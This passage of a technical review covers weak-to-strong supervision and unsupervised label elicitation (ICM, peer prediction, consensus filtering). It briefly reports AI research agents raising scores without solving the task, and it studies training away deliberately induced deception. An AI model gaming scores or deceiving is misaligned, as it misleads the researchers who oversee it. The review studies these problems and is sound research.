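The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. If a method's PGR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 runs would typically score about 0.25 above the method's average. That much luck couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.93, but it could easily reverse the order of methods that scored 0.78 and 0.75. The agents also found many ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

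A better test of the methods is to try them on tasks that the agents hadn't used. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, retuning their settings but not changing their design. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate for code.

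They also tried the EM posterior method at production scale, on a chat preference dataset with Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. (Anthropic's summary refers to this as the agents' most effective method, and the full account identifies it as the EM method.) The student's margins on the production data were too small to correct many labels. When the margins are near zero, the prior is near 0.5, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and the corrected label follows the supervisor.

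Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge. They asked it only for a single-token choice between A and B, and letting it reason first might have given larger margins. The result is little evidence about order symmetry, because they didn't test the 0.93 method in production. But it gives some reason to doubt that scores from a 4-billion-parameter student will hold for much larger students, and the researchers warn that ideas found on small models may not transfer to larger ones.

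### Smoothing weak labels over similar questions

A smaller study by Lang, Huang and Li (2026), *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, does report results with and without a consistency step. They changed the weak labels in two ways before training on them.

The first change replaces some weak labels with the student's own answers. A classifier estimates P(IK) ("the probability that I know"), the chance that the student would answer a question correctly. If P(IK) is above 0.8, training uses the student's answer instead of the weak label. The classifier learns from ARC, a dataset of science questions, with golden labels that show which questions the student got right.

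The second change is *graph smoothing*, which pulls each remaining weak label towards the labels of similar questions in the same training batch:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels in the batch

Questions with more similar activations get more weight in the average. If the weak label is 1 and the average is 0.2, the new label is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, smoothing can reverse a label only if the supervisor's probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56.

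With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, the PGR on three question-answering datasets was:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Smoothed weak labels | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Weak labels, plus golden labels from ARC | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Student's answers where P(IK) is high, weak labels elsewhere | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| The same, with smoothing | 71% | 41% | 45% |

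Smoothing alone closed much more of the gap on two datasets and had no effect on the third. The gaps were only about 10 points wide, so accuracy rose by 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ. Some of the improvement may not depend on the questions being similar, because mixing in any other labels makes every target less confident, which can by itself limit the damage from wrong labels. Smoothing with randomly chosen neighbours would separate the two effects.

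The third row shows that much of the method's advantage over plain training comes from golden labels. In that test, the student learned to predict P(IK) alongside the main task, but training never used the predictions to choose labels. PGR still rose by 9 to 20 points, and using P(IK) to choose labels added another 3 to 8 points.

The classifier may also fail where developers need it most. A classifier trained only on ARC was fairly good at identifying which reading comprehension and science questions the student could answer, with scores of 0.79 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it scored 0.48. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the student can answer a question, training replaces the weak label with the student's own mistake.

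### Selecting labels on which supervisors agree

Researchers can also use agreement among a weak model's answers to choose which weak labels to keep. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) has the weak model answer each question ten times, takes the most common answer as the label, and keeps the question only if enough of the ten answers agree. Raising the threshold increased the share of kept labels that were correct. Like voting across wordings, this filter does not remove errors that the weak model makes consistently.

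*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses several different supervisors instead of repeating one. Its student is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The reasoning answers biology questions, such as whether silencing one gene in a type of cell changes the activity of another.

Each step gets labels from two kinds of supervisor. A 32-billion-parameter model judges the step under three different prompts. Smaller models continue the reasoning from that step several times, and the step counts as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right final answer. The majority label becomes the training label. The method then measures two kinds of agreement:

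- **Self-consensus** is 1 minus the variance of the supervisors' labels for the step. If six supervisors split five to one, it is 0.86, and if they split evenly, it is 0.75.
- **Neighbourhood consensus** is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps.

Neighbourhood consensus identifies topics on which the supervisors rarely disagree, but it doesn't require similar steps to have the same label. If the supervisors unanimously call ten of the neighbours correct and the other ten incorrect, the consensus is still 1. This makes it a weaker condition than the neighbour check in Overlap Density.

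Chan and colleagues tested the trained model by having it choose the best of eight chains of reasoning about a cell line that was missing from its training data. Training only on steps where both supervisor consensus and neighbourhood consensus were high used about 62% of the labels and gave an F1 of about 64%, roughly the same as training on all the labels. Adding steps where the supervisors disagreed but neighbourhood consensus was high improved the result, though these steps were not much use without the first group.

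The team also selected whole chains of reasoning, aiming for equal shares of steps with high and low consensus of each kind, because the reliable steps alone tended to be easy. With 100,000 selected chains, F1 was 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for all 351,000. When a different model wrote the eight candidates, the full set did better, with 70.6% against 68.4% and 69.7% for two versions of the selection. The method saves a lot of training data, but its effect on F1 is small, and was positive in the first comparison and negative in the second.

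The weak supervision here is also unusually favourable, because the supervisors see the correct final answer when they judge each step, and the 32-billion-parameter judge is larger than the 4-billion-parameter student. The evaluation checks final answers and has no expert labels for the steps. A student that learned the supervisors' shared misconceptions about biology could therefore still score well if it picked chains that ended in correct answers.

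### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

The methods so far compare labels to see whether they match. *Peer prediction*, which economists developed to get honest reports when nobody can check them, rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a small model acts as the judge. The score of one model's answer, the source, against another's, the target, is:

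score = log *P*(target's answer given source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer)

Suppose the judge gives the target's answer a probability of 0.1 without seeing the source's answer and 0.4 after seeing it. The score is ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39. If the source's answer is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.05, the score is −0.69. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

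In theory, honest answers are an equilibrium under this scoring, meaning no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else answers honestly. The basic proof assumes all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large, varied groups of models. Neither result covers models that lie in the same way.

To test the scoring method as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions, and trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the judge used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter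 judge.

The experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deliberate damage, which is easier than teaching a student to surpass its supervisor. The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models. Honest copies also outnumbered deceptive ones by three to one. In a separate evaluation with a 7-billion-parameter judge, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter judge, honest answers scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

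The choice of judge matters just as much when the aim is to find correct answers. Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly three kinds of score correlated with correctness:

| Judge's parameters | Peer prediction | Consistency-based score | Judge's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
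| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The correlations look low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no variable. Peer prediction was the best of the three with the smallest judges, but with the largest it scored wrong answers higher, and asking the judge for a grade worked better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak judge depends more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and loses more points. They recommend trying several judges on tasks with golden labels and keeping the best, which again assumes that what works on those tasks will work on harder ones.

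The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher-scoring answers tended to be less accurate.

Qiu and colleagues describe their measure, peer prediction, as a form of mutual predictability, a term that internal coherence maximization (ICM) also uses. Peer prediction compares different models' answers to one question and subtracts what the judge could have predicted anyway. ICM compares labels on different questions, using one pretrained model to predict each label from the others. A mistake can therefore score well under peer prediction if most of the participating models share it, and under ICM if it follows the same pattern across questions.

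## Finding labels without a supervisor: internal coherence maximization

ICM uses no supervisor. Given a set of unlabelled questions, it searches for answers that fit together according to a pretrained model, then fine-tunes the model on them. A team largely from Anthropic, including Burns, introduced it in 2025 in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Like the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, it relies on what the model already learned in pretraining.

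People still have some input. They choose the questions, word the task, and write the rules for which labels conflict.

### Scoring a set of labels

The first part of ICM's score is mutual predictability. For each example, the pretrained model sees all the other examples with their labels and gives a probability for this example's label. ICM adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

*P* = sum over all examples of ln *p*(its label, given its question and all the other labelled examples)

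The best possible value is 0, when the model can infer every label with certainty from the rest. Labels that follow a concept the model recognises, such as "this solution is correct", come closer to 0 than a random mixture does. But so do labels that are all "true", because a language model tends to continue a pattern in its prompt. ICM therefore also counts contradictions:

*I* = sum over all *i* and *j* of *c*(*i*, *j*)

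Here *c* is 1 if the labels on examples *i* and *j* conflict and 0 if they don't. The sum covers each pair in both orders, so one conflict adds 2. The rules are simple. Two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and comparisons have to obey the order-swap rule. The full score is:

*U* = α*P* − *I*

The team started with α = 50. They illustrate the score with four claims whose correct labels are false, true, false and true. The claims below follow that pattern, but they and the probabilities are invented for illustration:

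- 17 × 24 = 398
- 17 × 24 = 408
- 13 × 31 = 393
- 13 × 31 = 403

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | α*P* | *I* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true (correct) | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false (reversed) | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The reversed labels are as consistent as the correct ones, so the CCS loss is the same for both. ICM can identify the correct set without outside information because the pretrained model has learned what "true" and "false" mean and assigns lower probability to the reversed labels.

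Labelling everything "true", as in the third row, scores highest despite containing two contradictions, because a conflicting pair lowers the score by only 2 points. A rise in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough to offset that. The team found that maximising *U* alone still left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

### The search

A dataset of 2,560 examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, too many to score, so ICM builds up one set of labels step by step. Its method is based on *simulated annealing*, which at first accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck, and accepts fewer of them later.

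1. **Seed.** Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any conflicts between them.
2. **Pick an example.** It may be unlabelled, or it may already have a label that the search can now reconsider. Unlabelled examples that share a rule with a labelled one get a much higher chance, for instance 100 times higher.
3. **Propose a label.** Show the model the other labelled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
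4. **Repair.** If two labels conflict, list every consistent way to label that pair and choose the one that gives the highest *U*. Repeat for other conflicts, up to a fixed number of times.
5. **Accept or reject.** Keep the result if *U* is higher than before the proposal. If *U* has fallen by *d*, keep it with probability e^(−*d*/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, and it falls with the number of steps *n*:

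*T* = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln *n*))

| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting a fall of 2 | Chance of accepting a fall of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 61% |
| 10 | 3.05 | 52% | 19% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 33% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 21% | 2% |

A drop of about 5 points in the score is normal. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so adding even a good label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 50 × 0.105 = 5.3 points, unless the new label makes the others easier to predict. This fits the team's experience that a large α usually gives better labels but makes the search reject too many labels. When the search was slow, they lowered α to 20 or 30 without using any validation data.

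The search repairs inconsistencies before deciding whether to accept a new label, so that it can change old labels that conflict with the new one. For example, it may have labelled several wrong solutions to a problem "correct" and then propose the same label for the right one. The new label contradicts all the old ones, so without repairing first, the search would probably reject it.

The published pseudocode keeps a repair only if it raises *U*, which could weaken this step. Such repairs could never turn the all-true labels in the example into the correct ones, because that would lower the score from −14.3 to −21.1. Repairs presumably help most early on, before a long run of "true" labels makes the next "true" so easy to predict.

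### Benchmark results

The team tested ICM on three tasks:

- **GSM8K:** judge whether a solution to a maths word problem is correct, including its intermediate steps (2,560 training and 2,971 test examples).
- **TruthfulQA:** judge whether an answer to a question is true (2,560 and 1,000).
- **Alpaca:** judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (2,048 and 933).

The student was Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on the other two. "Zero-shot" in the table means prompting the pretrained model without examples or fine-tuning.

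| Source of the answers | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning on golden labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | – | – | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, fine-tuning on ICM's labels came within 1.1 points of fine-tuning on golden labels. It also beat the labels of GPT-4o, a chat model trained extensively on human feedback. The CCS scores are 10 to 28 points lower, even though golden labels were used to choose the best layer and the better of the two signs. Some of that difference may come from comparing a small probe with a fine-tuned model.

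The TruthfulQA figure is probably too high. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this dataset used the golden labels to decide which answers belong together.

Alpaca is the only one of the three tasks that compares ICM with a real weak supervisor. One person labeled each training example, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead suggests that the model's judgments of helpfulness were closer to the majority's than a single annotator's were. With 933 test examples, though, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

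The researchers write that they were initially very sceptical because their results were so close to those from golden labels. They reran the search from a file with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. Shrivastava and colleagues, who were not part of the team, could not reproduce the published label accuracy with the official code.

Llama may also have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. The team replies that Llama's zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and that they had reformatted GSM8K and TruthfulQA. This is only moderately reassuring, since the low accuracy could also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt.

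### When people are consistent and wrong

The team also looked for a task on which language models are much better than people. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five annotators with extensive experience in reading and writing labelled 48 pairs for use as examples and 100 for testing. Their accuracy was 53.8% on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 50% for random guessing on either set.

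ICM reached 79.7%, against 80.5% with golden labels. Prompting the model with the human labels did much worse.

The only consistency rule here was order swap, and the human labels always satisfied it. A consistency loss therefore could not have corrected any of these labels, although about four in ten were wrong. ICM avoided these mistakes because it did not use the human labels.

It is less clear how much ICM added. The original team measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 65%, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with a slightly different prompt and 78% with golden examples. That gap is only about three points, so by their figures any search for labels had little room to improve accuracy.

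### Poems about the sun

ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model. To demonstrate this, the team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They then asked Llama 70B which poem was better, without mentioning the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

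The sun labels meet ICM's own standards. They obey the order-swap rule, and a model given enough of them as examples could learn to predict the rest. The search didn't find them because many other labellings are coherent too, and what the pretrained model learned about good poems has nothing to do with the sun.

A developer who wants something unusual therefore has to supply that information. The team expects people to stay involved, and suggests that developers write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to label which replies follow them, and then check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

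### Where the supervision comes from

If no one supplies labels, the information has to come from pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of this. It defines the *coherence* of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability under the pretrained model. The joint probability is the product of the first answer's probability, the second answer's probability given the first, and so on. Answers with high coherence are easy to compress, so preferring coherent answers means preferring simple explanations, where pretraining determines what counts as simple.

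They then consider a developer who has a few golden labels and many unlabelled questions, and wants to add a preference for simplicity to keep the model from overfitting. They prove that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from measuring simplicity with the closest available approximation to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that, in practice, this approximation is a pretrained model. The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the approximation is. A model that learned from text full of a popular myth may predict text very well but still be a poor guide on that subject.

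The proof also doesn't cover ICM exactly. ICM predicts every label from all the others, in both directions, which the researchers found difficult or intractable to analyse. The difference matters for systematic errors, as the whale claims show. Combining the student's beliefs about whales gave odds of 44 to 1 for the truth over the myth, or about 97.8% to 2.2%. Suppose that the model gives every other labelling a probability of zero:

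| Labels | Log of joint probability | ICM's mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | −0.02 | 0 |
| Myth | −3.8 | 0 |

The joint probability strongly favours the truth, but ICM scores the two sets of labels equally, because in either set any three labels determine the fourth with certainty. Since each mythical label is scored given the other three, the low probability that the model assigns to the myth as a whole doesn't affect the score. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in theories that justify beliefs by how well they support each other.

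A real model would be less certain, so the truth would probably keep some advantage. Also, when ICM reaches its first whale claim, the prompt contains no other whale labels, so the model has to rely on its own beliefs. It would most likely choose the true answer, and the other three labels would follow. On this account, ICM's success depends partly on starting with very few labels.

### Starting from wrong labels

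The team's tests of different starting points fit this account. On TruthfulQA with Llama 8B, they compared seeds with golden labels, random labels and entirely wrong labels. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop, but this should be rare with random labeling, since eight random true-or-false labels would all be wrong only about once in 256 runs.

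The search can recover from wrong seed labels because it revisits early labels and because newer labels soon outnumber the seeds. It also helps that the model doesn't simply adopt the convention in the seeds. If it had learned from them that "true" means false, most of the final labels would have been reversed.

But eight seeds are 0.3% of a training set of 2,560. A weak supervisor with 80% accuracy who labelled the whole set would add 512 wrong labels, many of which might support each other. The closest evidence is from the team's preliminary experiments, in which they labelled every example before starting the search. The search often got trapped in a poor solution, whether these labels were random or the model's own zero-shot predictions. The team gives no figures.

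The whale claims suggest how the trap might work. If all four start with the myth's labels and the search reconsiders one, the other three are in the prompt and make the mythical answer look certain, so the proposal step returns the same label. The repair step doesn't help because the labels don't conflict. A label that is wrong by chance has less support and should be easier to replace. However, a set that is half wrong, like the random one, may give the model no clear pattern to follow.

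Starting with no seeds doesn't work either. The model then has no examples of the task, and its accuracy is near chance.

A developer with a weak supervisor could use the supervisor's labels only for the eight seed examples. Judging from the worst-case test, mistakes in those labels would do little damage, but the labels would also contribute little. The team did not test starting from a supervisor's full set of labels and improving them. Their experience with zero-shot predictions gives reason to expect problems with this approach, though a supervisor's labels could be considerably more accurate than those predictions.

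### A version for long examples

ICM in its original form is hard to use at scale. Every labelled example has to fit in the model's prompt, and a conversation with a chat assistant can take thousands of tokens. The search also handles one example at a time. The team counted only 2 to 4 steps per example, but each step recomputes the probability of every existing label, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues report that labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four H200 chips.

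The team therefore designed a variant that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning:

1. Have the pretrained model label every example, and repair the conflicts.
2. Split the data at random into several parts, called *folds*, keeping examples that share a consistency rule in the same fold.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other folds and use it to relabel this one. Repair the conflicts again.
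4. Merge the folds, fine-tune the model on the new labels, and repeat from step 2.

With fine-tuning, measuring mutual predictability exactly would take one model per example. Splitting 5,000 examples into ten folds reduces this to ten models per round, each trained on 4,500 examples, and the models can train in parallel.

The variant also simplifies the repair step. In each group of related examples, it finds the label in which the model is most confident and changes the others to agree with it. For example, the model might assign a 0.7 probability of being correct to each of two solutions that give the answer 40, and 0.8 to one that gives 50. The repair then accepts the solution that gives 50 and rejects the other two, even if 40 is the right answer and the model was overconfident about 50.

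This variant starts by labelling everything with the model's own predictions, which is one of the starting points from which the original search got stuck. This may be less of a problem here, because each round replaces all the labels in a fold at once. But if the first predictions contain the same misconception in every fold, each copy of the model learns it from the other folds and repeats it in the labels it assigns.

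### Training assistants without human labels

The team's most ambitious test was to train a chat assistant. In the first version of their paper, they took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku and discarded the human labels. They used ICM with Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 of the comparisons, trained a reward model on those, and had it label the rest. They then trained a final reward model on the full set. It was 75.0% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

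They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku pretrained model. When the reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the replies, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

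The revised paper extends this work to Claude 4 Sonnet, and its reward model results are more mixed. With about 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, ICM's average RewardBench score was 0.69 using Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 using Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM has a clear advantage when human labels are scarce, since training on these comparisons with ICM's labels beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet.

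Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly better for Haiku and worse for Sonnet. Much of the gap for Sonnet seems to come from two hard parts of the test, on subtle chat comparisons and mathematics. Most reward models did little better than chance on these parts, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66.

The team explains that ICM is limited by what the model already knows, while good human labels can teach it something new. They still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman. The comparison between Haiku and Sonnet doesn't yet support this, because human labels did better relative to ICM with the stronger model. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the human labels were high quality, on tasks that people can still judge.

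### Moral judgements

Morality is a harder case for methods that claim to need no supervision, because people disagree about the right answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four pretrained models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B.

The first experiment used 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, although Llama 8B had been barely better than chance when asked directly. ICM also did better than chat versions of the same models, even when the chat models were given many human-labelled examples in the prompt.

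On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework, the gains were uneven:

| Framework | Model | Asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

Justice and deontology (judging by duties and rules) fell in between, with Llama 8B rising from about 58% to 80%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The relevant concept may also not be salient to the model. The utilitarian questions involve choosing the more pleasant of two ordinary scenes, such as a game of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle or one that tires him out for a nap, and a model may have no firm concept that settles such cases the way the annotators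 did.

The reference answers in these datasets are people's opinions. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what its participants thought, not as a standard of what is right. High accuracy therefore means that ICM recovered a widespread view among English-speaking crowd workers, which is useful if the goal is an assistant with conventional morals. It is only weak evidence that ICM would find the truth where most people are mistaken, because a model that predicts popular opinion would score perfectly on these datasets.

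A third test measured social bias. It combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". The pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases and the chat models in 9.85%, compared with 4.1% for ICM's labels. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

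ICM is well suited to this test. For each right, the dataset has 213 nearly identical claims that differ only in the group. If a model affirms the right for most groups and denies it for a few, the exceptions are hard to predict from the majority, and the search tends to remove these scattered errors. But some of the denials may have been accurate. For example, not everyone can leave their country in practice, and all the models made fewer errors when the claim said that people *should* have the right.

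Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000. The reward model's accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM-based reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

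### Labelling as someone else

ICM can also recover opinions that the model is not supposed to share. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to infer the values of particular personas. ICM's labels served as examples in the prompt, and the model then had to answer new questions as the persona would:

| Dataset | ICM's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% | 71.2% |
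| OpinionQA | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% | 79.2% |

This is useful to a developer who wants an assistant to represent many points of view. But one of those points of view could be a weak supervisor's, and ICM does not score the truth higher than that view if both are equally easy to predict.

As a control, the study used labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. The model did worse with them, so the benefit of ICM's labels does not come only from their accuracy.

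## Which parts of coherence maximization raise accuracy

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a similar control on its own benchmarks. ICM's labels contain some mistakes, and if a pretrained model tolerates mistakes well, any labels of the same accuracy might work just as well. To test this, the ICM team made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, and used each set as examples in Llama's prompt. ICM's labels gave substantially better results every time.

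This seems to conflict with the 2023 results on synthetic supervisors, where students filtered out random errors and copied learnable ones. The results may differ because ICM's mistakes come from the student itself. Suppose the student would answer 80% of questions correctly after seeing perfect labels, and ICM's labels are wrong on exactly the other 20%. Copying those mistakes doesn't lower the student's accuracy. If random errors affect 20% of the labels instead, four-fifths of them fall on questions that the student would have answered correctly, and they make the pattern in the labels harder to recognise. The team gives a similar explanation, that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better.

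The control doesn't show which part of ICM produces such labels, since the search combines mutual predictability, consistency rules and a gradually growing prompt.

### Removing the consistency rule

The team tested one part directly by running ICM without its consistency rule. Results were only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label. One possible reason is that Llama's zero-shot accuracy on Alpaca was no better than guessing, so its predictions for individual comparisons were too weak to outweigh a long run of identical labels in the prompt.

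Removing the logical consistency rule often left ICM's best results intact and mainly made bad runs more likely. The team therefore considers mutual predictability the most important term, and says it probably enforces many looser relationships between labels that nobody could write down as logical rules.

But they didn't run the opposite test, which would keep the consistency rule and remove mutual predictability. The closest comparison in their paper is with CCS, which uses consistency alone but trains only a small probe.

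### Simpler methods on the same benchmarks

Shrivastava and colleagues came closer to the missing test in January 2026. They listed five things that could explain ICM's accuracy:

- **Random examples:** even randomly labelled examples show the model what the task is and how to format an answer.
- **Bootstrapping:** the model's predictions become examples in the next prompt, which may improve the next predictions.
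- **Confident examples first:** the model may label easy questions early and use them to help with hard ones.
- **Logical consistency:** the rules exclude many wrong combinations of labels.
- **Mutual predictability:** the search favours labels that the model can infer from each other.

They then built simple methods from the first four, without any search for mutual predictability. They used the ICM team's datasets and Llama models, with similar settings. They labelled training examples with each method, then either put those examples in a prompt or fine-tuned on them.

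The table shows what share of the gap between the untrained model and the same model with golden labels each method closed. This share is like PGR, except that the baseline is the untrained model instead of a weak supervisor.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels as examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping, with contradictions repaired | 83–100% | 91–99% |

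**Random examples** produced a surprising amount of the accuracy gain. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of prompting with golden labels. Four random examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. But on GSM8K, random labels never exceeded about 61%, while golden labels reached about 68% with 16 examples. In identifying which blog post a man wrote, the model did significantly worse with random examples than with none.

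**Repairing contradictions** was one of the two most useful parts. On Alpaca, the model scores both "A is better" and "B is better", and the repair marks the higher-scoring claim true and the other false. Suppose positive scores mean "true" and the claims score 1.3 and 0.7. Judged separately, both would be marked true, but the repair keeps only "A is better". In effect, this cancels any general tendency to answer "true", much as normalising the activations does for CCS.

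On GSM8K, the repair uses the highest-scoring solution to set the labels of the others, similar to the repair in ICM's variant for long examples. If no solution has a positive score, the repair rejects them all.

Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions repaired in this way, without bootstrapping or search, almost matched golden fine-tuning on both Alpaca and GSM8K. Shrivastava and colleagues repaired only the training labels, because a developer may have only one answer to judge when using the finished model. The GSM8K test set also pairs one right solution with one wrong one, which would have made repair at test time unrealistically easy.

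On TruthfulQA, the repaired predictions were not enough. When a question invites a misconception, the model may be most confident in that misconception, in which case the repair marks the true answers false.

**Bootstrapping** was the other useful part. Shrivastava and colleagues took zero-shot predictions, used eight of them as examples for a second round, and used predictions from that round as examples for the final answers. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that achieved with golden examples. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't improve much until at least two rounds had been run, and on Alpaca it had little room to improve. More rounds or longer prompts added one or two points at most.

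**Starting with confident examples** made little difference. Keeping only the most confident quarter of the predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds it was not much better than choosing at random.

### Whether mutual predictability still matters

These results weaken the case for searching explicitly for mutual predictability, at least on these benchmarks. After the follow-up experiments, Fabien Roger, who worked on both papers, became more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for ICM's success. The revised ICM paper still describes mutual predictability as the most important term.

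The two positions are closer than they seem, because bootstrapping also tends to produce labels that predict each other. It shows the model existing labels when choosing each new one, although it never measures mutual predictability. The control with random errors also suggests that a model learns better from labels that fit its own understanding. A developer may therefore benefit from mutually predictable labels without running ICM's compute-intensive search.

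Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the idea on probes by comparing CCS with an unsupervised probe that searches for consistent labels that a classifier can predict from each other. The two performed about equally well, often very close to a probe trained on golden labels. They explain that both methods favour a wide margin, which is a split that leaves few examples near the boundary. In CCS this preference comes from the confidence term, and in the other probe it comes from the requirement that held-out labels be easy to predict. ICM's large advantage over CCS therefore disappears when both methods use probes, although this comparison used different datasets.

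### How the TruthfulQA rule leaked golden labels

TruthfulQA's results need a separate correction. The ICM paper describes its rule for this dataset as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule used the golden labels, requiring two answers to a question to have the same predicted label if and only if they had the same golden label.

One example of the problem is the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" The dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers, all with the golden label "false".

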